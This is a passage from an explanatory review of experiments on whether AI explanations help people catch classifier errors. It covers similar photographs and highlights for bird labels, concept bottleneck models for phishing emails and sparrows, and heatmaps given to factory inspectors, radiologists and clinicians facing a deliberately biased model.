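| SHAP highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% | 16.8 points |
| Two similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% | 28.3 points |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% | 23.1 points |

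(The last column is not in the paper. It shows how much more often people switched to right advice than gave up a right answer when the advice was wrong. Casolin and colleagues averaged each participant's own rates and entered 50% for anyone with no relevant cases, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from the hotel reviews.)

Every group's final accuracy was higher than both its initial accuracy and the classifier's. This is complementary performance, but people achieved it with the label alone, so the explanations don't account for it. Final accuracy was highest without any explanation, but with about 70 people per group, a difference of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance, and the paper does not claim a real difference.

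The tests do support some differences in reliance. Taken together, the two groups that saw similar photographs switched to right advice 16.6 points more often than the group with highlights (99% confidence interval 0.3 to 32.9). They also gave up right answers 12.8 points more often than the group with the label alone (95% interval 1.0 to 24.6). Casolin and colleagues chose these comparisons after seeing the data but used Scheffé's method, which widens the intervals to allow for that.

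The tests do not show that adding similar photographs to the label made people switch to correct advice more often than the label alone did. The only effect of adding photographs that the tests support is a harmful one. The lower rates with highlights than with the label alone could be due to chance.

The gap column shows no sign of better error detection either. People with similar photographs followed more right advice and more wrong advice than people with the label alone, and the gap between the two was no wider. The four groups rank in the same order by the sensitivity measure d′ as by the gap, with the label alone first.

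As with the hotel reviews, the same behaviour would look like a success if the classifier were more accurate. If it were right 86% of the time, the same formula would give an accuracy of about 75% for either display with photographs and 73% for the label alone.

Casolin and colleagues also divided participants by whether their first answers were at least as accurate as the classifier's. Results differed between displays only among the more accurate participants, who had the most correct first answers that they could change to wrong ones, and even there the evidence was weak. In this group, only those who saw no explanation both improved on their first answers and beat the classifier.

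Participants could see reference photographs of the candidate species throughout. If similar images help mainly by showing people what a species looks like, as the picture experiments suggested, participants had little to learn from two more photographs, though these could still make the label more convincing.

### Guessing the classifier's label

In a second part, the same people looked at four new birds and guessed which species the classifier had chosen. They saw their group's kind of explanation but not the label, and the group without explanations saw only the photograph. Casolin and colleagues called an explanation high-quality if both similar photographs showed the classifier's predicted species, and low-quality if only one did. They graded each bird's highlights in the same way as its similar photographs.

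When the classifier was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw similar photographs guessed the classifier's label 33.6 points more often (plus or minus 21.0) than people who saw only highlights. When the classifier was right and the explanation was low-quality, they guessed it 29.1 points less often (plus or minus 23.9). Each combination of right or wrong label and high- or low-quality explanation had only one bird, so an unusual photograph could account for much of either result.

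The researchers intended this task to measure how well people understood the classifier, but they admit that participants may have worked out what it predicted without knowing why. Someone who sees two photographs of elegant terns can guess that the label is "elegant tern" even if she doesn't know how the network tells terns apart.

This skill did not help in the first part, where participants already saw the label and had to judge whether it was right. Two good photographs of the wrong species make it easy to guess what the classifier chose, but if they closely resemble the new bird, participants can also easily believe that the choice is correct.

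In this experiment, similar photographs revealed the classifier's wrong labels better than highlights did, but people who saw the photographs gave up more right answers than people who saw no explanation. A researcher who chose a display by the second task could therefore pick one that makes overreliance worse. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) warns against replacing the real decision with an easier task or a questionnaire.

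### What the examples contained

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, found the reverse of the ranking in the income and biography study. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In a second, 561 people judged whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. The researchers chose these tasks because people feel they know more about reoffending, as 83% of participants in a pilot study reported.

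In Wang and Yin's study, participants made each of 32 predictions twice, before and after seeing the classifier's. Some saw no explanation. The others saw one of four kinds: the importance of each feature to the model, the contribution of each feature to that prediction, the nearest neighbours, or a counterfactual, which shows what would have to change for the classifier to predict the other answer. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, feature-based explanations helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, while example-based explanations did not. Wang and Yin mainly conclude that the effects vary greatly with how much people know about the task.

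These experiments were much larger than the one in which 26 participants thought aloud. They averaged more than 100 people per group, and each person made 32 decisions. The two displays contained different information, so the results for examples do not contradict each other.

| Experiment | Similar cases shown | Could the display reveal a failure on a similar case? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, incomes and biographies | Two nearest training cases, with the true label and the classifier's prediction | Yes, directly |
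| Wang and Yin, reoffending and forests | Nearest neighbours that the classifier had labelled correctly | No |
| Casolin and colleagues, birds | Two nearest training photographs, without labels | No |

Examples helped people reject wrong predictions only in the first of these experiments, where they could see the classifier's past mistakes, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Showing only neighbours that the classifier had labelled correctly, as Wang and Yin did, might do harm, because it makes the classifier look reliable on the kind of case it may have just got wrong.

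The results for features are harder to explain. Showing people the features behind a decision helped in Wang and Yin's experiments but not in the studies of incomes, biographies and birds. This may be because participants knew more about some subjects than others. Someone with opinions about why people reoffend can object when the classifier relies on an odd fact about a defendant, but few people have opinions about which pixels should identify a sparrow. However, most people also know something about what determines income, and features didn't help there. The income study was much smaller than Wang and Yin's, so its result is less certain.

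### Four combinations of label and explanation

Similar training photographs can hint that a classifier is wrong even when they are shown without labels, but the hint can be misleading. One real classifier correctly called a bird a Nashville warbler, although the three most similar training photographs showed three other species. Someone who knows birds could notice the mismatch and might wrongly doubt the classifier.

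Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) studied such mismatches in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (XAI means explainable AI). They distinguished whether the label fits the bird from whether the explanation fits the label. A written explanation is sound if it correctly describes the species the classifier named, and unsound if it contains a factual error about that species. A set of three similar photographs is sound if all three show the named species, and unsound if at least two show something else.

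The answers combine in four ways. The table gives an example bird for each combination, with the explanation a language-generating model wrote for it. In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues use three of the four to illustrate the problem.

| | Sound explanation | Unsound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right label** | "Magnolia warbler": yellow belly, black stripes on the breast, grey head. All true of the species. | "Cerulean warbler": white belly, grey head. The species does not have a grey head. |
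| **Wrong label** | "American goldfinch": small and yellow, with black and white wings. True of goldfinches, but the photograph shows another bird. | "Yellow-billed cuckoo": the description includes a black wing, which the species lacks, and the bird is not a cuckoo. |

A person who judged labels by the soundness of the explanation would do well with the magnolia warbler and the cuckoo. She would wrongly accept the goldfinch and wrongly reject the cerulean warbler. To catch the goldfinch error, she would have to compare the description with the photograph instead of with what she knows about goldfinches. (The same four combinations occur when a display lists named concepts, because a model can detect a property that the bird does not have.)

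*Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) names the two failures. The white-box paradox occurs when a good explanation persuades someone to accept a wrong label. The XAI halo effect occurs when a bad explanation dissuades someone from accepting a correct one, and is named after the tendency to let one trait of a person influence one's opinion of their other traits.

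An unsound explanation can also help. In one case that Morrison and colleagues describe, the classifier labelled a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, and the three most similar training photographs all showed Tennessee warblers. The explanation was unsound by the definition above because it did not match the label, but it showed the correct answer to anyone who could recognise the species.

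### Birders and wrong labels

Morrison and colleagues recruited 136 people through birding and conservation groups and through Prolific, a website for research participants. They gave everyone a short identification test and used the scores to divide them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. About half of each group saw written explanations, and the rest saw three similar photographs without species names.

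Each participant identified 12 birds, first alone and then with the classifier's label and an explanation. Each of the four combinations had three birds, so the classifier was right half the time. Some explanations used words such as "definitely", some used "might be", and some used neither. The wording had no detectable effect on reliance, although 31 participants said afterwards that the wording should depend on the classifier's confidence.

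The clearest result concerns experts who had named a bird correctly before the classifier gave a wrong label. When the three photographs were unsound, they kept their right answer in 57% of cases. When all three photographs showed the wrong species that the classifier had named, they kept it in only 29% (p < 0.01). (One passage of the paper describes this effect the other way round, but the regression behind it agrees with these figures.)

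Consistent photographs also seemed to make the experts follow right labels more often, by 16 points, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.10). The increase for wrong labels was larger, at 28 points. So a consistent set of photographs made experts more willing to accept the label in general, but did not help them notice errors. One participant wanted the system to use confident wording when all the reference pictures matched, which suggests that people take this agreement as a sign that the label is right.

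It would often be reasonable for experts to treat photographs of several different species as a warning, because such photographs might well be more common when the label is wrong. In this experiment the warning couldn't be useful, because Morrison and colleagues showed equal numbers of sound and unsound explanations both with right labels and with wrong ones. The experiment shows that experts respond to agreement among the photographs, but not whether doing so would help or hurt them with an ordinary mix of cases.

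The 57% may have another cause. When the label was wrong and the three photographs were unsound, they showed a mixture of species in only 40% of cases. In the rest, all three showed the same species, but not the one the classifier had named. Sometimes this was the correct species, as with the Tennessee warbler, so an expert who had already answered "Tennessee warbler" would have seen three pictures that confirmed it. The published figures don't show how often the photographs matched the correct species, so some of the difference may come from photographs that supported the right answer rather than from sound photographs that undermined it. The sound and unsound sets also contained different birds, about ten in each, and some may have been easier to recognise.

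Casolin and colleagues' experiment helps with this problem because nearly all its similar photographs were sound by the same standard, and it included a comparison group that saw only the label. The participants, who were not experts but had reference pictures, also gave up right answers more often when they saw such photographs. Together the two experiments make a fairly good case that convincing examples of the wrong species do harm, though neither would be enough alone.

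Non-experts reacted differently because almost none of their initial answers were right. The published accuracy figures imply that, before seeing any advice, those who later saw photographs gave only about 25 right answers out of 300 (8%), and only some of these were for birds that the classifier got wrong. Morrison and colleagues found no difference between sound and unsound photographs in how often non-experts kept such answers, but they were unlikely to detect one with so few cases.

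For these people, the photographs mattered when the classifier was right. They switched to its label 26 percentage points more often with sound photographs than with unsound ones (p = 0.01). Their final accuracy was 49.3% with sound photographs, almost exactly what they would have scored by accepting every label, and 36.7% with unsound ones. A non-expert who sees three different birds beside a right label has a reason to doubt the label but doesn't know enough to dismiss that doubt.

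Soundness had much weaker effects in written explanations. The rate at which experts kept their right answers differed by 9 points between sound and unsound explanations, which could be chance (p = 0.41), and the rate at which non-experts switched to right labels differed by 3 points (p = 0.68). Morrison and colleagues warn against ranking the two formats on this basis, because the explanations contained different information and were unsound in different ways. The written ones were also so short and general that many would have fitted several species. A description such as "small bird with a white belly" gives people little reason to accept or doubt the classifier's answer.

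Experts' final answers were right for 55% to 57% of the birds, compared with 50% for the classifier, so they achieved complementary performance. But the classifier's accuracy was only 50% because of how the photographs were selected. It was right on 1,609 (86%) of all 1,864 test photographs from the same bird families. No group saw only the label, so it is also unclear whether the explanations contributed to the experts' improvement.

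### Wrong reasons for right labels

Cabitza and colleagues tested whether a misleading explanation can do harm even when the label is right. They had 22 master's students in artificial intelligence solve 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated version of ChatGPT. The advice was right on 13 puzzles, with a correct explanation on seven of them and a misleading one on the other six. One puzzle asked which word did not belong. The advice was "flowers", which was right because the other words were names of flowers, but the explanation given was that they were colours.

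When the advice was right, students were less accurate on puzzles with misleading explanations than on those with correct explanations (p < 0.001), and the effect was large. A score from the puzzles with correct explanations would be higher than one from the puzzles with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. Differences in difficulty don't seem to explain this, because the puzzles with misleading explanations were, if anything, easier. The difference in accuracy was largest for the students who did worst overall.

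The students' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of puzzle (p = 0.086). Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice that the explanations were misleading. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of the halo effect, in which people reject right advice because a bad explanation makes them wary. If the students noticed nothing wrong, it is unclear what made them wary.

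The students may have followed the explanation instead of the answer. A student who reads that the other words are colours might go back to the list and choose a word that is not usually a colour. This would produce errors without lowering the student's confidence, but the published results can't confirm that this happened. The researchers call the study exploratory, which fits its size of 22 students and six puzzles of the critical kind.

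Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, looked at what happens after the advice stops. They asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. One group had no help, a second received advice without explanations, a third received advice with correct explanations, and a fourth received advice with incorrect explanations. All participants later classified buildings on their own, and the researchers analysed how they described their reasoning.

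People who received incorrect explanations of correct advice did worse both while they had the advice and when they had to work without it. Their descriptions showed that they had learned faulty ways to tell the styles apart. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a cathedral "Gothic" but explains that Gothic churches have round arches. (They have pointed ones; round arches are typical of Romanesque churches.) A student who knows nothing about architecture accepts the label and gets the answer right. When she later has to identify a Romanesque church without the classifier's label, she calls it Gothic because the explanation taught her to associate round arches with that style.

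She would probably also be worse at checking the classifier. If it later labelled a Romanesque church "Gothic" and highlighted the round arches, the highlight would match the rule she had learnt, so she would have no reason to object. This is an inference, because Spitzer and colleagues measured how well people classified buildings by themselves, not how well they spotted wrong labels.

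## Named concepts: phishing emails and sparrows

In the cathedral example, the explanation mentioned the arches, but the classifier may not have used them to reach its label. A concept bottleneck model is meant to avoid this problem by calculating its label only from the properties it displays. An encoder scores the input on a few named properties, or concepts, such as "striped chest", and a simple predictor then turns the scores into a label.

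*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for neural networks that graded arthritis in knee X-rays and identified birds. Users can also edit the concepts in these models. If a radiologist sees that the model has labeled a blemish on the X-ray as a bone spur, she can switch "bone spur" off, and the predictor calculates a new grade.

### A missed striped chest

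Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a model of this kind to tell two North American birds apart, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. Its encoder scores six concepts from −1 (clearly absent) to 1 (clearly present). The predictor multiplies each score $c_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

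$$P(\text{Savannah}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i c_i$$

The label is "Savannah" if this probability is at least 50%, which means that $s$ is zero or more. Suppose for simplicity that the weight is 1 for concepts that suggest a Savannah sparrow and −1 for those that suggest Le Conte's. The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow, but the encoder misses its striped chest. (The scores are invented, but Bogani and colleagues illustrate their model with the same mistake.)

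| Concept | Suggests | Encoder's score | After the user's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | Le Conte's | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Warm-coloured chest | Le Conte's | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Plain sides | Le Conte's | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Crested head | Savannah | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| White throat | Savannah | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Striped chest | Savannah | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| Sum *s* | | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Probability of Savannah | | 45% | 85% |
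| Label | | Le Conte's | Savannah |

A model can get a concept wrong and still get the label right. Here the missed stripes counted towards Le Conte's, so the mistake is a reason to doubt that label. If the model had labelled the bird a Savannah sparrow despite missing the stripes, correcting the mistake would have strengthened the case for that label. A user can tell whether a mistake casts doubt on the label if she knows which species each concept suggests, or she can click on the concept and see what happens to the label.

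The screen shows a blue box for each concept the model detected and a grey box for each one it did not, but it does not show the scores. If the eyebrow score in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the label would be "Savannah", but none of the six boxes would change colour. Bogani and colleagues warned participants that the same boxes could appear with different labels.

A label can also be wrong when the model detects every concept correctly. Suppose a bank really does write to tell a customer that it will block her card tomorrow. A model that detects a warning and time pressure may label the email fraudulent. The customer has no concept to correct, but if she knows how her bank writes, she may see that these two concepts are poor evidence of fraud.

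Koh and colleagues tested editing concepts with a program instead of people. The program replaced the detected concepts with the true ones, which made the models considerably more accurate. The researchers called the result for birds optimistic because it assumed that experts never misidentify a concept.

Earlier experiments with people were less encouraging. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) let participants change the facts of a case and see how the prediction changed. Participants found this useful but were no more accurate. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri et al., 2024) also found no significant gain in accuracy when 18 machine-learning experts could choose which parts of a photograph a bird classifier used. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions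 on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington et al., 2025) gave concept bottleneck models to 12 dermatology specialists and 104 blackjack players. The players agreed with the model more often when they saw its concepts, but editing the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy for the players or the specialists. With only 13 players per group, the blackjack experiment could have missed a sizeable benefit.

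### Two experiments with four groups

Bogani and colleagues ran one experiment with emails and one with sparrows, with 363 and 342 participants after exclusions. Each experiment had four groups of 85 to 95 people. The first group worked unaided, the second saw only the model's label, the third saw the label and the six concepts, and the fourth could also edit the concepts. Comparing the groups separates the effects of the label, the concepts and the editing.

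Each participant judged 10 items, five from each class, and received no feedback. The model was right on eight of the 10. Participants gave a single answer after seeing whatever help their group received.

In the email experiment, participants decided whether a message was legitimate or fraudulent. Three concepts suggested fraud ("problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction") and three suggested a legitimate message ("update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request"). To make it harder for participants to ignore the concepts and rely on other clues, the researchers replaced names with placeholders and removed senders' addresses, which are one of the best checks people have on a real email.

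| Correct answers | Emails, all | Emails, model wrong | Birds, all | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 76% | | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 55% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Concepts shown | 83% | 68% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Concepts editable | 83% | | 83% | 89% | 60% |

(The paper prints no number for the empty cells. The figures marked "about" follow from the other two columns for birds and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.)

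### Emails: fewer wrong labels accepted

On emails, all three groups with help were more accurate overall than the unaided group, and they did not differ significantly from one another. They differed only on emails that the model got wrong, where people who saw the concepts were right on 68%, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047, after a correction for 12 comparisons).

With two classes, this means people accepted 45% of the wrong labels without the concepts and 32% with them. Judging from the overall figures, both groups accepted roughly 87% of the right labels. So the concepts seem to have reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance, and d′ rose from about 1.3 to about 1.6. Few displays in other experiments have produced this pattern.

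People who saw the concepts were not significantly more accurate on these emails than people working unaided (p = 1). The label alone may have led people into mistakes they would not have made by themselves, and the concepts may have prevented most of them. The label's harmful effect is uncertain, because the drop in accuracy from the unaided group to the label-only group could be due to chance (p = 0.218).

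The result is also based on only six misclassified emails, and each participant saw two of them. The group with editable concepts had the same information on the screen, but its advantage over the label-only group on these emails was smaller and not statistically significant.

On ordinary emails, the model was right 92.3% of the time. If people accepted its right and wrong labels at the rates above, they would be right on about 85% of ordinary emails, with or without the concepts, so they would do better to accept every label. The 85% estimate may be too low, since the researchers deliberately included many emails that people had found difficult in an earlier test.

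### Sparrows: more right labels accepted

On the sparrow task, people who saw the concepts were significantly more accurate than unaided people, whether they could edit the concepts (p = 0.005) or not (p = 0.016). People who saw only the label were not significantly more accurate than unaided people (p = 0.512). However, neither group with concepts was significantly more accurate than the label-only group, so these results don't show that concepts help more than a label alone.

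The groups differed significantly only on birds that the model got right. Unaided people named 74% of these correctly, and the groups with help named 85% to 90%. On birds that the model got wrong, unaided people tended to do best, but not significantly. The label and the concepts mostly made people follow the model, which helped because the model was right eight times out of ten. If it had been right only half the time, people who saw the concepts but could not edit them would have done no better than unaided people.

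As in the earlier bird experiments, some of the benefit may have come from learning about the species rather than from the model's explanations. Before the task, every group saw three photographs of each species. Only the two groups given concepts also read a list of the six features, with the species each one suggests and pictures showing where to look. In the email experiment too, only the groups given concepts were told beforehand that time pressure suggests fraud. A label-only group that read the same list would show how much the model's detections add.

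Exclusions may also have affected the comparison. In the sparrow experiment, the researchers excluded 196 people for failing at least one attention check, including 130 from the unaided group but only nine from the group with editable concepts. The unaided people who remained may have been unusually careful, which would make the help look less useful than it was. To replace the excluded people, the researchers stopped assigning participants at random after the first 400, but they report the same results for those 400 alone.

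### People who never edited a concept

About a third of the participants who could edit the concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). As a whole, the group that could edit left most of the wrongly detected concepts unchanged, but changed them more often than correctly detected ones. Participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected sparrow concepts and 5% of the correctly detected ones, compared with 22% and 9% for emails.

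When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never edited, accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86% on sparrows, which was significantly higher than with the label only (p = 0.049). Accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on wrong predictions and from 89% to 91% on right ones. Because the rise was larger on wrong predictions, they attribute the overall rise mainly to people resisting the model's errors better. But there were four times as many right predictions, so the smaller rise contributed more. The people who edited were significantly more accurate than the label-only group on right predictions (p = 0.031) but not on wrong ones (p = 1).

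The exclusion also makes the comparison unfair, because people who edit may be more motivated, and the label-only group still includes its less motivated members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement with emails.

However, the exclusion moved the email results in the same direction. In the published regressions, before the exclusion, the odds of a correct answer on emails were about 1.15 times as high with editable concepts as with the label alone, and afterwards they were 1.41 times as high. For sparrows, the ratio rose from 1.39 to 1.91. Participants were no more accurate on emails where they had edited something (82%) than on the others (83%), so self-selection is a natural explanation for the improvement with emails. Motivation may also matter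 more with sparrows, because participants have to study features they have never looked for before.

The paper has better evidence than this that editing helps. On sparrows, participants were right on 88% of the birds where they had edited a concept and 79% of the others, and the difference remained significant among people who edited at least once. Differences in motivation between people can't explain this result, because the same people judged both sets of birds. But participants may have known the right answer before they edited. The instructions asked them to adjust the concepts to match their own view even if they agreed with the label, so someone who had already recognised a Savannah sparrow might have clicked on "striped chest" to complete the record.

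The fairest test compares everyone who could edit the concepts with everyone who could only look at them. On emails, both groups were 83% accurate. On sparrows, accuracy was 83% for those who could edit and 82% for those who could only look. The option to edit made no detectable difference in either experiment.

### When the model gets a concept wrong

Bogani and colleagues also used the sparrow experiment to look for something like the XAI halo effect. For example, people might reject a correct label because the model missed an obvious white throat. Two of the researchers checked by eye which concepts each photograph showed, then counted the model's mistakes. It never made more than two per photograph.

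When the label was right and people could not edit the concepts, each mistake in the concepts multiplied their odds of accepting the label by 0.72, though this decline could be due to chance (p = 0.415). If 90% of people accept a right label when all the concepts are correct, this means about 87% with one mistake and 82% with two. People who could edit the concepts showed no such decline, and the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042). The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

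Editing could plausibly help in such cases. Someone who clicks on the white throat that the model missed sees that the label is still "Savannah", so she knows that the mistake did not affect it. Without editing, she would know only that the model had made a mistake. But people who edited concepts gave the system lower ratings than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice. Dealing with its mistakes may have lowered their opinion of it, though sceptical people may also be more inclined to edit.

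Some concepts were of little use even before anyone checked them. The published figures imply that the encoder found a crested head in about nine of the 30 test photographs of Savannah sparrows and about nine of the 29 of Le Conte's sparrows, so its output for this concept gave almost no information about the species.

The concepts shown on screen may also differ from what the model responds to. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines models for the collection of 200 bird species that the sparrows came from. Classifiers trained on the true concepts of each photograph identified only about 37% of the birds, whereas the reported accuracy of concept bottleneck models is typically above 70%. The concept scores in those models therefore probably contain information beyond the concepts they name. For example, the score for "curved beak" might reflect clues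 to the species elsewhere in the picture.

Bogani and colleagues made this less likely by training the predictor on the collection's concept annotations rather than the encoder's scores, and by excluding both sparrow species from the encoder's training. But the encoder could still infer "striped chest" from something other than stripes, and a user who inspected the chest would then be checking the wrong part of the bird.

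### The conditions for a benefit

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are more likely to help if users are unsure of the answer, if the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and if users edit them. This fits the results for overall accuracy fairly well. Most participants were unfamiliar with sparrows, and the two researchers who checked the concepts agreed on 90% of them for the sparrows, compared with 74% for the emails. However, the tasks differed in both familiarity and the clarity of their concepts, so the experiments cannot show which of the two mattered.

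The value of editing also depends on whether correct concepts lead to correct labels. Given the annotated concepts, the predictor labeled all 59 test sparrows correctly, because the collection assigns its concepts by species. For emails, it was right 93% of the time with the annotated concepts and 92.3% with the detected ones, so correcting every concept in every email would have fixed few of the model's errors overall. This could explain why editing was associated with higher accuracy on sparrows but not on emails, regardless of how clear the concepts were.

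The three conditions do not explain the error-detection results well. The only significant improvement on wrong predictions came in the familiar email task, with the vaguer concepts, among people who could not edit anything. Participants knew from experience what legitimate emails look like, so they could judge whether an "operational tone" was a good reason to trust a message. Few could have judged whether a warm-coloured eyebrow was a good reason to call a bird a Le Conte's sparrow. One possible explanation is that people need to know enough about the subject to question whether the concepts justify the label, but neither experiment tested this directly.

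## Explanations shown to professionals

If people must know a subject before they can question an explanation, professionals should be able to use explanations that laypeople cannot. To judge a red patch on a chest X-ray, for example, a person needs to know what a lung lesion looks like, as a radiologist does. However, the expert birders in Morrison and colleagues' experiment often gave up correct answers when they saw convincing photographs of the wrong species.

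### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave heatmaps to professionals whose task closely resembled their daily work. They ran one experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland and another online with radiologists in the United States.

The 48 factory workers had an average of 13.8 years' experience. They had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing or wrong component. Every worker saw a quality score from 0 to 100 for each board. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the classifier could be wrong, but not how accurate it was. About half of them also saw a heatmap of the areas where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

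Most boards were faultless, so a worker who approved them all would have been right 86% of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who approved everything would score only 50%.

The 113 radiologists had an average of 13.5 years of experience. They looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion, and saw the same kind of score with or without a heatmap.

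| | Factory, score only | Factory, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| d′ | 2.61 | 4.06 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

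(The last row follows from the two rows above it. The classifiers alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the boards and 82.2% on the X-rays.)

Factory workers who saw heatmaps followed more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones than workers who saw only the score, and both differences were statistically significant. Both groups took about five seconds per board. Workers who accepted every prediction would have been right on 97.5% of the boards. Based on the rates in the table, workers with heatmaps were right on about 98.6% and workers with only the score on about 93.3%.

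The classifier's accuracy figures imply that it missed two defects and raised three false alarms, so the results for wrong predictions come from only five boards. The published percentages also imply that 22 workers saw only the score and 26 saw heatmaps. On those five boards, workers who saw only the score accepted about 15 of 110 wrong predictions, and workers who saw heatmaps accepted about 4 of 130. Both groups judged the same boards, so the difference can't come from one group having easier errors, but five other errors might have been harder to see.

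Expertise does not seem to explain this success. Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people from Mechanical Turk who had never worked with the boards, and heatmaps helped them about as much as they had helped the factory workers. Balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, and the share of defects found rose by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0.

A likely reason is that a missing component is easy to recognise but hard to find on a crowded board in a few seconds. If the classifier raises a false alarm because of dust, the heatmap shows the worker where the dust is. If the classifier misses a defect, the heatmap may still show a faint mark in the right place even though the score stays above 90.

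Heatmaps also raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy, by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). But radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the wrong predictions, so the gain came entirely from following more of the right ones. Over 50 X-rays, a radiologist with heatmaps followed about 4.4 more right predictions and 0.3 more wrong ones than a radiologist without them. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions widened only from 30 to 33 points. Here too the classifier was wrong on just five images, so the drop in overruling could be due to chance.

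The practical benefit was fewer false alarms. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, but judging by the published figures, radiologists with only the score also suspected a lesion in about 32% of the X-rays without one, compared with about 23% for those with heatmaps. That reduction would spare some patients a needless CT scan. A cautious radiologist may be reassured by a heatmap with nothing marked on it, but would be just as reassured if the classifier had missed a lesion. Moderators had a similar problem with toxic comments that had no highlights, which gave them nothing to check.

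In their discussion, Senoner and colleagues write that experts with heatmaps were more likely to follow right predictions and to overrule wrong ones, but their figures support the claim about overruling only for the factory workers. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, nevertheless quote the statement as evidence that heatmaps help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. They are defending explanations that only approximate a model's reasoning against critics who consider them worthless for that reason. The radiologists' gain supports their broader point that an approximate explanation can make doctors more accurate, but it is weak evidence that doctors use heatmaps to detect errors.

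### Predictions from a biased model

The classifiers in these two experiments made occasional mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, instead tested the effect of a model with a consistent fault that its heatmaps reveal. The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

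Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For six of the patients, they also saw a model's ratings of these conditions. Clinicians in the explanation group saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray on which the model based each rating.

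Some ratings came from a standard model that the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate, and others came from models they had trained to be biased. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia from signs of old age, such as low bone density.

| Change from unaided accuracy of 73% | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

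The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the figures for the standard model. These figures don't separate the model's right ratings from its wrong ones, so the extra 1.5 points with heatmaps may reflect clinicians agreeing more often with a mostly accurate model.

If clinicians had recognised that the model was biased and ignored its ratings, their accuracy would have returned to about 73%. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, and Healthcare Dive reports that this was not statistically significant. The explanations therefore did not reliably help clinicians notice the bias.

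This is surprising, because the heatmaps gave about as clear a warning as a heatmap can. In an example from the University of Michigan, the heatmap marked areas outside the lungs of a patient who did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. They may not have looked closely, or they may have thought the heatmap was imprecise but the rating was sound. In the study of incomes and biographies, some people also accepted labels after objecting to the explanation.

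Even a clinician who understands the heatmap learns only that the model has a bad reason for its rating, not whether the patient has pneumonia, because old people do get pneumonia and a rating based on age is sometimes right. A worker inspecting a circuit board can look where the heatmap points and see the answer, but a clinician looking at an old person's highlighted bones still has to rely on her own reading of the case. Clinicians who relied on that alone were wrong about a quarter of the time.

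### Marked regions and example images

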